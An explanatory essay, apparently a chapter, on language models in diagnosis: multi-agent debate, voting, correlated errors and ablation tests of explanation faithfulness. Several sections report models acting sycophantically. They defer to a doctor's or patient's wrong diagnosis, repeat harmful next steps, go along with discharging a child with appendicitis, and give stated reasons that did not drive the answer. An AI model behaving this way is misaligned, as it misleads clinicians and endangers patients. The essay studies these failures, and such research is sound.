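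For findings, the patient's record corresponds to the story. A doctor with a long record and only a few minutes to read it is in much the same position as the crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with a 5,000-word text. Those crowdworkers gained most from short quotations linked to their place in the text. Exact quotations from the record for and against a clot may likewise help the doctor more than two well-written arguments.

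The notes of the woman with chest pain, however, don't establish whether she has a clot, whereas each story contained evidence that decided the question. The two sides disagree mainly about how much each finding should count, and quotations can't show that.

The experiments also made both answers equally or almost equally likely, so people could pick whichever side argued better. In diagnosis, the two answers are rarely so balanced. Suppose 15 of 100 similar patients have a clot, and a doctor picks the correct side 70% of the time, whether or not the patient has one. She would side with the case for a clot in about 36 patients, of whom only 10 or 11 (29%) would have one. If she picked the correct side 88% of the time, as the best judges of debates did, 56% of the patients she judged to have a clot would have one.

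## Models assigned to argue opposite sides of a diagnosis

In the experiments on fact-checking and debate, a person read the arguments and decided. In some medical systems, copies of a language model argue and decide before a doctor sees anything. Developers instruct one copy to propose a diagnosis, another to argue against it and a third to decide. Each copy with its own instructions is called an agent. The doctor may see the whole exchange or only the result.

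### An Angel and a Devil

*Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes DxChain, a system that turns a hospital record into a list of diagnoses. The model first sorts the record into acute problems, long-standing conditions and risk factors. It then plans an investigation and predicts each test's result before seeing it. If a result contradicts the prediction, the model makes a new plan.

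The argument comes in the third stage:

1. A judge agent labels each diagnosis on the draft list as confident, ambiguous or incorrect. It removes the ones that don't fit the evidence and sends only the ambiguous ones to debate.
2. An agent called the Angel defends each ambiguous diagnosis. Its prompt tells it to describe what could happen if doctors missed the condition and to cite a test or scan.
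3. An agent called the Devil attacks the diagnosis. Its prompt lists grounds for removal, for example that nobody is treating the condition, that it is only a symptom, or that another diagnosis already covers it.
4. Each side reads the other's arguments and replies.
5. The judge keeps, discards or renames the diagnosis, and the model writes the final list.

The two agents therefore argue mostly about whether a diagnosis is important enough to list, not about whether the patient has the condition. If the draft list for the woman with chest pain included "chest pain", the Devil could reasonably strike it out because it is a symptom. The Angel would defend pulmonary embolism by pointing out that a missed clot can kill, which is a good reason to order a scan but isn't evidence that she has a clot.

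Lv and colleagues tested DxChain on records from a Boston hospital. With GPT-4.1-mini as the underlying model, it named the main diagnosis correctly in 85.0% of about 4,260 heart cases, compared with 74.1% for the same model with an ordinary prompt and 77.1% for the best of four other multi-agent systems. In 2,400 abdominal cases, DxChain scored 90.7%, compared with 89.8% for the model writing out a chain of thought. DxChain could look up similar past patients only for the heart cases, which may explain part of the larger gain there. The abdominal cases also left less room for improvement.

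The researchers tested the stages on 1,000 heart cases, adding one at a time to see what each contributed. A program counted a diagnosis as correct if its wording was close enough to that of a diagnosis in the record.

| Stages in use | Main diagnosis correct | Diagnoses listed per patient | Listed diagnoses that were correct | Recorded diagnoses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 74.1% | 6.7 | 49.5% | 23.6% |
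| Profile added | 75.4% | 11.0 | 44.4% | 34.7% |
| Planning added | 86.7% | 17.1 | 40.5% | 49.4% |
| Judge and debate added | 86.3% | 13.6 | 48.2% | 46.9% |

Planning produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The judge and the debate removed about 3.5 diagnoses per patient from the list, and the percentages imply that roughly nine in ten of those were wrong. The shorter list helps the doctor reading it, but the judge and the debate did not improve the main diagnosis. The test added the judge's screening and the debate together, so a single prompt to shorten the list might have worked just as well.

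### An earlier simulation with a devil's advocate

A smaller and older study reported a much larger effect. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 16 cases in which a cognitive bias had led doctors to the wrong diagnosis. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models, only the information the doctors had before the mistake.

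One agent played a junior doctor and proposed a diagnosis. A second agent, also playing a junior doctor, acted as devil's advocate. In the most successful version, a third agent played a senior doctor who pointed out possible biases, and a fourth recorded the conclusions. The first agent then named the most likely diagnosis and one alternative.

The researchers ran each of the 16 cases five times. The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs, but after the discussion one of the two final diagnoses was right in 61 of them (76%). In one case, a young woman had a sudden sharp pain in her chest when she breathed, and her X-ray report mentioned nothing abnormal. The first agent diagnosed a pulmonary embolism. After the discussion, it correctly changed this to a collapsed lung, which the X-ray report had missed. Three doctors read the same cases, giving 48 answers in total. Their first choice was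 right in 13 answers, and either their first choice or one of their alternatives was right in 23.

The discussion achieved less than the rise from 0% to 76% suggests. Ke and colleagues prompted the first agent to make swift assumptions, and allowed it one guess before the discussion and two afterwards. All three versions they tested included the devil's advocate, so the results can't show what that role added. They also didn't test the obvious alternative of asking the model for two diagnoses from the start.

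### The same number of calls without a debate

A debate between agents takes several calls to the model, and a model often does better with several attempts. A fair comparison therefore allows the same number of attempts without debate, usually by asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer.

Outside medicine, debate loses much of its advantage when compared with a vote among independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports tests of 23 small models, in which three agents debated for three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 percentage points on three sets of questions about maths, general knowledge and common sense, but did no better than a vote among nine independent answers. Choi and colleagues found in 2025 that voting alone accounted for most of the reported gains on seven benchmarks, according to *Automated Detection and Classification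 of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026).

Other results differ by task and model. In *MADIAVE* (2025), agents inferred product features missing from a listing. With ten calls each, debate was right 87.9% of the time and voting 86.7%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses that cancelled out. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports the worst result for debate. On hard maths problems, Ministral 3 8B, a small model, was right 24.7% of the time alone, 20.7% after a debate between copies, and 48.3% when each copy reviewed its own work without seeing the others.

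Those copies had no assigned sides, so the result is weak evidence about a Devil whose job is to object. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) is more relevant. It tested a devil's advocate based on Ke's design on 2,000 hospital cases. In each case, the model had to pick the patient's diagnoses from a list that also contained wrong ones. The table shows how often it picked exactly the right set.

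| Model | One answer | Vote among ten sampled answers | Vote among agents with identical prompts | Devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.3% | 45.1% | 66.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 60.5% | 60.8% | 58.6% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.6% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 65.5% |

The devil's advocate was the best of these four methods on Gemma and the worst on GPT-OSS. On Llama, the vote among identical agents beat the devil's advocate while using about a third as much text. The study wasn't a fair test of the ten-answer vote. Lu and colleagues set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the ten answers were probably almost the same. That setting also makes it hard to explain why a vote among identical agents helped Llama so much.

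*Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) is the closest match in medicine. Almasoud tested four ways of using GPT-5.1 on 302 rare disease cases. An exact diagnosis earned full marks and a closely related one earned half.

| Design | Calls | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 48.5% |
| A resident lists three diagnoses, a senior cuts one, an attending physician chooses | 3 | 50.0% |
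| Three specialists work separately, a chairman combines their views | 4 | 49.8% |
| A proposer, a critic, the proposer's reply and a judge | 4 | 27.3% |

The specialists scored almost twice as high as the debate when both methods used four calls. Almasoud tested only GPT-5.1, which also marked the answers, but marking errors or chance are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

*AI Consilium* (2026), which presents a benchmark for second opinions from medical agents, recommends separating the effects of extra attempts, different roles, the way a system combines answers, and the exchange between agents. The DxChain and Ke studies did not separate these effects.

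### Copies of one model can share a mistake

Voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The majority's accuracy stays at 80% if the agents always make the same mistakes, and a unanimous vote then gives the doctor no more information than a single answer.

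Copies of one model learned from the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes specialist agents that all ran on DeepSeek-R1. During discussion, they changed their diagnoses in 7.3%, 8.1% and 22.0% of cases on three sets of patients. In the other cases, they may have kept their diagnoses because copies of one model add little to each other's reasoning, or because the diagnoses were already right. Counting how often the copies separately give the same wrong diagnosis would test more directly whether they share errors.

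Shared errors are also the best reason to assign opposite sides. If a model strongly favours pneumonia for the woman with chest pain, nine attempts may produce nine votes for pneumonia. An agent told to argue for a clot has to look for evidence of one, and may bring up the flight that the others ignored. But it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

Giving an agent a new way to check the evidence may help more than giving it a new role. *Dialectic-Med* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about medical images. On one question set, a single agent scored 60.5%, and a debate in words alone raised this to 63.2%. When the opposing agent could also test which parts of the image supported the diagnosis, the score rose to 72.5%. On a second set, the same three setups scored 66.5%, 69.3% and 78.2%.

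### How the wrong side wins

From his logs, Almasoud's debates seem to have gone so badly because the wrong side often persuaded the judge. He had instructed the critic to find a contradiction however strong the diagnosis was, and it often raised a plausible but irrelevant objection that led the judge to abandon a correct answer. The proposer's defence also often persuaded the judge to keep a wrong answer that the critic had rightly challenged. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the exchange in 44% of cases, but the final score was 27.3%.

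The debate lowered scores most in some of the easiest cases. For allergic diseases, the single agent scored 10 out of 10 and the debate scored 4. The judge seems to have treated the critic's objections as evidence, although the critic would have objected to any diagnosis. Almasoud's outline of the procedure lists three texts that the judge received, and the patient's notes aren't among them. If the judge didn't have the notes, it couldn't check either side's claims.

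A judge can also side with a minority for good reasons. In Lu and colleagues' system, specialist agents vote on each diagnosis, and a lead agent reads their reasons when they disagree. For one patient, two specialists rejected mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because there was no abscess or sign of wider illness. A third accepted it because the breast was red and swollen. The lead agent correctly sided with the third, reasoning that the missing signs appear only in more advanced cases. Lu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the lead agent picks the better argument. With the newer GPT-5.4, the whole system picked exactly the right set of diagnoses for 75.7% of patients, compared with 74.7% for a single agent.

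The agents' own confidence is a poor guide to which side is right. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports policy debates among ten leading models of the time. The researchers assigned the sides and asked each model in each round how likely it was to win. Evenly matched opponents should each estimate about 50%, but the models' estimates were consistently far higher. Larger models and models trained to reason step by step were no better. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, averaging 65%, but their estimates varied much more.

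A doctor could run a similar check, although expecting to win a debate is different from believing a diagnosis, and none of the debates in that study were about patients. If the agent arguing for a clot puts the probability of a clot at 75% and the agent arguing against it puts the probability of no clot at 75%, the two add up to 150%, so at least one is too high. A doctor who read only one of the estimates would not see the conflict.

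### What clinicians thought of visible disagreement

Seeing where the agents disagreed may be useful to a doctor even if the final answer is no better. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22 psychiatry clinicians, 14 of them still in training. The system used data from phones and short questionnaires to predict a person's mental health two weeks later, so the task was prognosis rather than diagnosis.

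Four agents separately assessed the same data for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep. Another agent combined their assessments, and the four could object to its summary for up to three rounds. None of them had instructions to take an opposing side. Each clinician read two reports from this system and two from a single agent, then rated them out of 7.

| Rating | Single agent | CHORAL |
|---|---|---|
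| Helped identify alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 |
| Helped find grounds for challenging the judgement | 4.45 | 5.07 |
| Helped separate what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 |
| Helped prioritise concerns for follow-up | 4.95 | 5.02 |
| Amount and organisation of information | 4.70 | 4.50 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. One clinician said that a disagreement led them to check the patient's data to see which interpretation had better support, as designers of such systems hope. Koh and colleagues collected opinions about the reports but didn't measure whether the clinicians' own predictions became more accurate, or whether they relied on the system more when it was right. CHORAL also had extra ways to retrieve evidence and display its reasoning, so we can't conclude from the ratings that having several agents made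 the difference.

CHORAL's predictions for 74 college students were only slightly better than the single agent's. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and bad outcomes, was 67.3%, compared with 63.9% for the single agent and 67.2% for assuming that nothing would change. But that assumption can never predict a decline, and CHORAL correctly predicted 118 of 295 declines. Without its final stage, in which an agent combines the views and a review follows, CHORAL correctly predicted 137 declines but raised about 420 false alarms instead of about 295. As in DxChain, the final stage mainly removed items, most of them wrong.

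The clinicians had little interest in reading the full exchange during a visit and mostly wanted to see what the agents had disagreed about, what had changed and what was still unresolved. One said they would probably not read every exchange, but that just knowing the answer had been "checked from several angles" made them a little more comfortable using it. All the agents ran on the same model, and Koh and colleagues warn that agreement between the agents is not independent confirmation.

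## What happens when the person asking has already chosen a side

When agents debate a diagnosis, the developer decides which side each one argues. But a doctor who types a prompt often has a diagnosis in mind, and her wording can reveal it.

Suppose the doctor treating the woman with chest pain types, "I'm fairly sure this is pneumonia. Do you agree, and why?" The model might answer, "Yes, pneumonia fits well. She has a raised temperature, yellow sputum and pain on one side, and the cough came before the breathlessness. An infection also explains the fast pulse and the low oxygen." Every finding it lists is in the notes, but the model leaves out the flight. The doctor may feel that a colleague has reviewed the case and agreed. If the doctor had written that she was fairly sure it was a clot, the model might have argued for a clot just as confidently.

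A model may agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A doctor who asks for the strongest case for pneumonia knows that she requested one side. The problem is harder to notice when she asks for an independent opinion and the model repeats her own with added reasons.

### How a doctor's opinion changes the model's list

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models at 21 settings, which differed in how much reasoning a model did before answering. At each setting, the model worked through every case 20 times in each of three conditions:

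- It saw only the description of the case.
- It also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the expert's next steps.
- It saw the same list without the correct diagnosis, along with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

The models copied a great deal from the expert doctor, even though their instructions were to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor. When they could see the expert's list, the share of runs in which a model named at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The equivalent share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

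The expert's input made the correct diagnosis appear on the model's list more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The misleading input made it appear less often, by 5.4 points. The gain is harder to interpret than the loss, because the expert had already named the correct diagnosis and a model could improve just by copying it. With the misleading input, some models dropped the correct diagnosis because the doctor hadn't mentioned it, even though the doctor's list didn't argue for a wrong one. The models could list only three to seven diagnoses, so the copied ones may have left no room for it.

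Results varied widely around the average. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting lost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, but extra reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. All these models now have successors, so a hospital would have to test the one it uses.

Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading next steps as potentially harmful. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that could cause death, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11%. These percentages are consistent with a total of only 27 potentially fatal steps, and a step counted as repeated if it appeared in any of the 20 runs. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the average repetition rate across all models fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The same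 filter kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps.

### Arguing with the model

The researchers then asked each model to pick one diagnosis from its list, using only runs in which the list contained the correct one. A simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had picked wrongly, and for a wrong one if it had picked correctly. In the hardest version, the clinician argued for a wrong diagnosis that the experts in the published case had found difficult to dismiss, and gave reasons that fitted the case.

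| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong | Chance that the clinician is right if the model gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 80% |

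The last column treats the model's change of answer as a finding with a likelihood ratio, just as the first section treated a convincing argument. It assumes that the clinician and the model disagree and are equally likely to be right. A doctor learns almost nothing when GPT-4o switches to their answer, because it does so for nearly everyone who disagrees with it.

If a model rarely changes its answer, its continued disagreement with a doctor is only weak evidence that she is wrong. When GPT-5 with reasoning keeps its answer, the chance that the doctor is right falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the model usually keeps its answer even when she is right. If GPT-5 without reasoning kept its answer, the chance would fall from 50% to 20%.

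Weaker alternatives were less persuasive in 20 of the 21 settings, but GPT-4o still gave up a correct answer 79% of the time for a diagnosis that only an inexperienced doctor would have considered.

Giving reasons had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct answer 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician only named the diagnosis. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that reasons may give some models something to criticise, while a diagnosis alone looks like an expert's judgement, but they didn't test this.

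*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in five other models. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false medical claim, the models gave in 8.7% of the time if the user cited nothing and 5.7% if the user cited several invented sources. When the false claim was part of the first question, invented sources raised the error rate from 2.0% to 3.1%. Models also gave in more often to users who said they were physicians (9.0%) than to laypeople (5.1%), which is a disadvantage for a doctor who wants an honest objection.

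These rates are close to the two lowest in the table and far below the other four. The questions may explain part of that gap. Ping and colleagues used general medical questions with settled answers, and a plausible alternative diagnosis is probably harder to refute than a wrong answer to one of those.

### Patients who arrive convinced

Patients can steer a model too. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned 1,273 medical exam questions into conversations between a simulated patient and six older models. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed one of the wrong answers and emphasised whatever supported it, without leaving out the contrary facts. After three rounds, the model chose among four answers.

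| Model | Neutral patient | Convinced patient | Convinced patient, broader prompt | Convinced patient, second model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 54.0% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 29.6% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 39.8% | 65.8% |

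Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 points. Between 47% and 81% of the errors matched the patient's belief, compared with the 33% expected if a model picked among the three wrong answers at random. Some of that excess would have occurred anyway, because the researchers had chosen the most misleading wrong answer as each patient's belief.

The broader prompt, an instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects, improved every model's performance, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points. A warning about the patient's bias improved performance in four models and reduced it in two, and an instruction to separate objective from subjective information reduced it in four.

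In the last column, a reasoning model called o1-mini read the finished conversation and chose the answer. The improvement may be partly because o1-mini was better at the questions. When it spoke to the convinced patients itself, it scored 85.1%, about 10 to 21 points more than when it read other models' conversations with them. With neutral patients, the gap was only 2 to 9 points, so some of the bias seems to have carried over from the earlier conversation.

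Newer models are better at resisting a patient's insistence on a wrong diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock et al., 2026), simulated patients named a wrong diagnosis and repeated it for three turns without adding any findings. When that diagnosis was close to the correct one, nine models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations on average, compared with 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the patient claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it, but Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, did half the time.

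GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations where the patient suggested a close alternative, usually to a diagnosis the patient hadn't named. Patients who expressed only mild doubt changed the models' leading diagnoses more often than most patients who named a condition. So a doctor who keeps her diagnosis to herself can still change the model's answer by sounding unconvinced. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since the models' first answers were sometimes wrong.

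### Why agreement may not be a second opinion

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, and a model working alone diagnoses 80 correctly. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the doctor's errors are independent of the model's, they will agree on 62 patients and both be correct for 56 of those, or 90%. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the diagnosis is right.

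Now suppose the model repeats the doctor's opinion for half of the patients. They agree on 81 patients and are right on 63 of them, or 78%. If the model always repeats her opinion, they agree on all 100 and are right on 70, no better than the doctor alone. When the model repeats her opinion more often, she sees more agreement but should trust that agreement less.

### Who should go first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared consulting a model before answering with consulting it afterward. The trial involved 70 American physicians in the winter of 2024–25 and used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The 27 physicians in the model-first group could read the system's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The 43 in the clinician-first group pasted their own answers into the system with the case and could then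 revise them. The system was also designed to produce a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis, with brief evidence for and against it.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Clinician first | 82% |
| Model first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = .026), but the groups listed evidence for and against each diagnosis equally well. Experiments on skin disease, described in a later section, also varied the order.

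This doesn't show that doctors should always read the model's answer first. GPT-4 did better on these cases than the physicians did alone, so anything that made them follow it would tend to raise their scores. Reading a less accurate model's answer first could lower their scores, as wrong suggestions did in the mammogram study. Scores also fell in some cases when physicians saw the model's answer second. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

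The trial also can't show whether the table of agreements and disagreements helped, because no group used an ordinary chatbot. Everett and colleagues credit their design because an earlier trial with the same cases found almost no benefit from GPT-4. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in this one. The 75% score came from the clinician-first group's first answers, so some of that group's gain could also come from looking at each case twice.

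In the clinician-first group, the physicians' answers influenced the model even though it was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering theirs. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. The sample covered only two of the six cases, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

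A doctor could avoid both problems by writing down her diagnosis, keeping it out of the prompt, and comparing the two answers afterwards. Neither group in the trial was meant to work this way.

### Withholding an opinion without withholding information

Lopez and colleagues recommend asking the model for a list of possible diagnoses before telling it the doctor's own, at least with models that tend to agree with the user. The doctor should save that first list, because the model may drop it once she starts to argue.

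Leaving the diagnosis out of the prompt isn't enough if the task assumes one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) describes a request to write notes sending a five-year-old home on antibiotics despite clear signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. A safety prompt didn't change this. Of the five models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

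A doctor can hide which side she favours by asking for the case for a clot in one session and the case against it in another, since she makes both requests whatever she believes. None of these studies tested that method directly, but the results with o1-mini suggest that the sessions should be separate, because a model that reads an earlier conversation can pick up its bias. Each reply would still argue for one side, so she needs a third session, with only the notes and a neutral question, to get the model's own ranking.

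Separate sessions can't correct a biased summary. If the doctor suspects pneumonia and leaves the flight out of her description, none of the three sessions will include that fact. Pasting in the original notes is safer.

But a doctor who says too little may leave out information the model needs. If the patient has told her that the breathlessness came on within seconds, she can add that as a finding without saying what she thinks it means. Sometimes her most useful contribution is the diagnosis she suspects, such as a rare disease the model wouldn't have listed. She can share it after saving the model's first list.

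How the doctor words her input affects the answer. Lopez and colleagues added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to that input. With the misleading list, the statement raised the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the correct diagnosis from 67.3% to 73.0%, slightly above the 70.5% it reached without the doctor's input. GPT-5 without reasoning also recovered what it had lost, and both models kept the benefit of the expert's list. But the statement did little to help GPT-5 rank the correct diagnosis first and didn't reliably stop it from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

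## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer

A model that adopts a doctor's opinion may not mention that opinion in its explanation. When the doctor suggested pneumonia for the woman with chest pain, the model agreed and cited her temperature, sputum and pain. But if it would have agreed just as readily had the doctor suggested a clot, its answer came from the doctor's suggestion rather than the findings it cited.

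The difference affects how much weight the doctor should give the model's answer. Suppose the doctor discovers that the thermometer was faulty and the woman has no fever. If the reported fever contributed to the answer, the doctor should give the answer less weight. If the model only repeated the doctor's opinion, its answer deserved no weight even before the doctor checked the thermometer.

When a doctor asks a model to argue for or against a diagnosis, the result is advocacy. She should judge it by whether its findings are in the record and by what it leaves out, not by whether its reasons are the ones that led the model to an answer. Those underlying reasons matter when she also asks for a verdict, such as which of the two arguments is stronger and why. They also matter if she takes the case for a clot as a sign of how the model would diagnose the patient on its own. That would be a mistake,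 because the model would have argued against a clot from the same notes if asked.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer by changing the input and observing what happens to both. Asking the model how it reached a verdict isn't enough, because its reply is also generated text and may be just as unfaithful.

### Deleting a finding that the model cited

The most direct test, called ablation, has four steps:

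1. Give the model the notes and ask for a diagnosis with reasons.
2. Delete one of the findings it cited and ask again in a new session.
3. Restore that finding, delete the next one, and repeat.
4. Count how many deletions changed the answer.

The first prompt about the woman with chest pain returned pneumonia, "given the raised temperature, the cough with sputum and the pain on one side". The table shows invented results for an ablation of that answer, in which the researcher can see the probability the model gives to each diagnosis.

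| Deleted from the notes | Pneumonia | Clot | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 25% | Pneumonia |
| Raised temperature | 55% | 33% | Pneumonia |
| Cough and sputum | 35% | 50% | Clot |
| Pain on one side | 65% | 25% | Pneumonia |
| Long flight | 75% | 13% | Pneumonia |

Of the three findings the model cited, only the cough with sputum changed the answer when it was missing, so the test would count one reason in three as causal. The probabilities show that the temperature also contributed, though not enough to change the answer. The pain made no difference, because it fits a clot and pneumonia equally well. The flight lowered the probability of pneumonia by ten points, but the explanation left it out, so a researcher who deleted only the cited findings would miss its effect.

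### How often a deletion changed the answer

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran this test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, all of which now have successors. They used 100 questions from MedQA, which is modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps per question, each with an exact quotation from the question. A program then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the model the question again. Only 10% to 12% of these replacements changed the answer.

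Afolabi and colleagues' figures don't support a result they also claim, that deletions improved the models' answers more often than they harmed them. Such a result would be strange if the deleted findings had mattered.

| Model | Correct with the full question | Deletions that spoiled a correct answer | Deletions that fixed a wrong answer | Correct after a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 5% | 31% | 90% |
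| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 11% | 14% | 78% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 9% | 22% | 84% |

The 31% for ChatGPT-5 applies to the eight questions it originally got wrong, and the 5% to the 92 it got right. One deletion per question would therefore correct two or three answers and spoil about five. In all three models, deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected, as expected if at least some of the cited findings affected the answers.

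Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six other models, most of them small enough for a hospital to run itself, on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time overall, 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues call this the "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers by a shortcut, then justify them with plausible clinical language.

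A more mundane explanation is that some answers change whatever the researcher does. A model that guesses at random among five options will give a new answer 80% of the time after any deletion, so it would score high on faithfulness. A model with high confidence in its answer will score close to zero, even if it used every finding it cited. Models are more often wrong on questions where their answers vary, so wrong answers would look more faithful even if the explanations were equally good.

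The data fit this explanation. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times unchanged, the six models repeated the same answer in 73% to 96% of runs, or 88% on average. Asking again would therefore change the answer at least 12% of the time, about half the rate after a deletion, assuming the models were allowed to vary as much in both tests. On the questions where MedGemma's answers varied most, 90% of deletions changed the answer, compared with 4% on the questions where MiniMax's answers varied least.

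In one of the researchers' worked examples, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts for its answer, and the researchers counted three of them as causal. Two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are not in the case description as printed. The model inferred them, so there was probably nothing to delete, and its new answers may have been due to chance.

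The remedy is to ask the unchanged question as many times as the altered one and compare the two rates. Neither audit did this. With that comparison, deleting a finding can show that it mattered to a particular answer, but not that it had no effect.

### Two reasons that do the same work

Afolabi and colleagues include a question about a six-month-old boy with silver hair and repeated infections. The model quoted "recurrent bacterial infections" in one of its steps, so the program deleted those words from the question. The next sentence still said that doctors had admitted him several times for bacterial infections. The deletion therefore removed almost no information, and an unchanged answer would not show that the model had ignored the infections.

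Separate findings can overlap in the same way. A model might answer "pneumonia" if the woman's notes mention either a fever or yellow sputum, and "clot" if they mention neither. If the notes mention both, deleting either one alone doesn't change the answer, because the other remains. Each finding then seems irrelevant, although together they determine the answer. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make this objection to Afolabi's test in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Deleting one step at a time, they argue, can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats something still in the text. Overlap could also explain part of the correctness paradox, since an easy exam question often contains several clues to the same answer.

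Deleting findings in combination helps. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, divided each of 900 cases into six or eight findings and gave five small open models every possible combination, up to 256 versions of a case including the complete one. For each version they calculated a score, v, for how strongly the model preferred a diagnosis to its closest rival. The joint effect of two findings is:

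interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

Suppose the imaginary model gives pneumonia a score of −1 with neither finding and +1 with the fever alone, the sputum alone, or both. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + (−1), or −2. A negative value means the findings together add less than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction would be zero if the findings contributed independently, as in a simple sum of weights of evidence.

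A large interaction isn't necessarily a mistake, because findings overlap and compete in sound diagnosis too. Five medical reviewers examined 130 of the strongest interactions from one of the three sets of cases and judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 came from a group of 20 in which a finding that was absent, or that spoke against the diagnosis, had increased support for it. In several, "no recent travel" made a model favour an asthma attack or another condition that has little to do with travel. Tests of single findings detected none of the 11, and tests of pairs detected four. (Combinations of three detected all of them, but the researchers had drawn the sample from those combinations.)

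The sample deliberately included suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 isn't an error rate, and the models were far less capable than current ones. The weakness still matters for a two-sided argument, because a case against a clot depends heavily on what the patient lacks, such as a swollen calf or a history of cancer.

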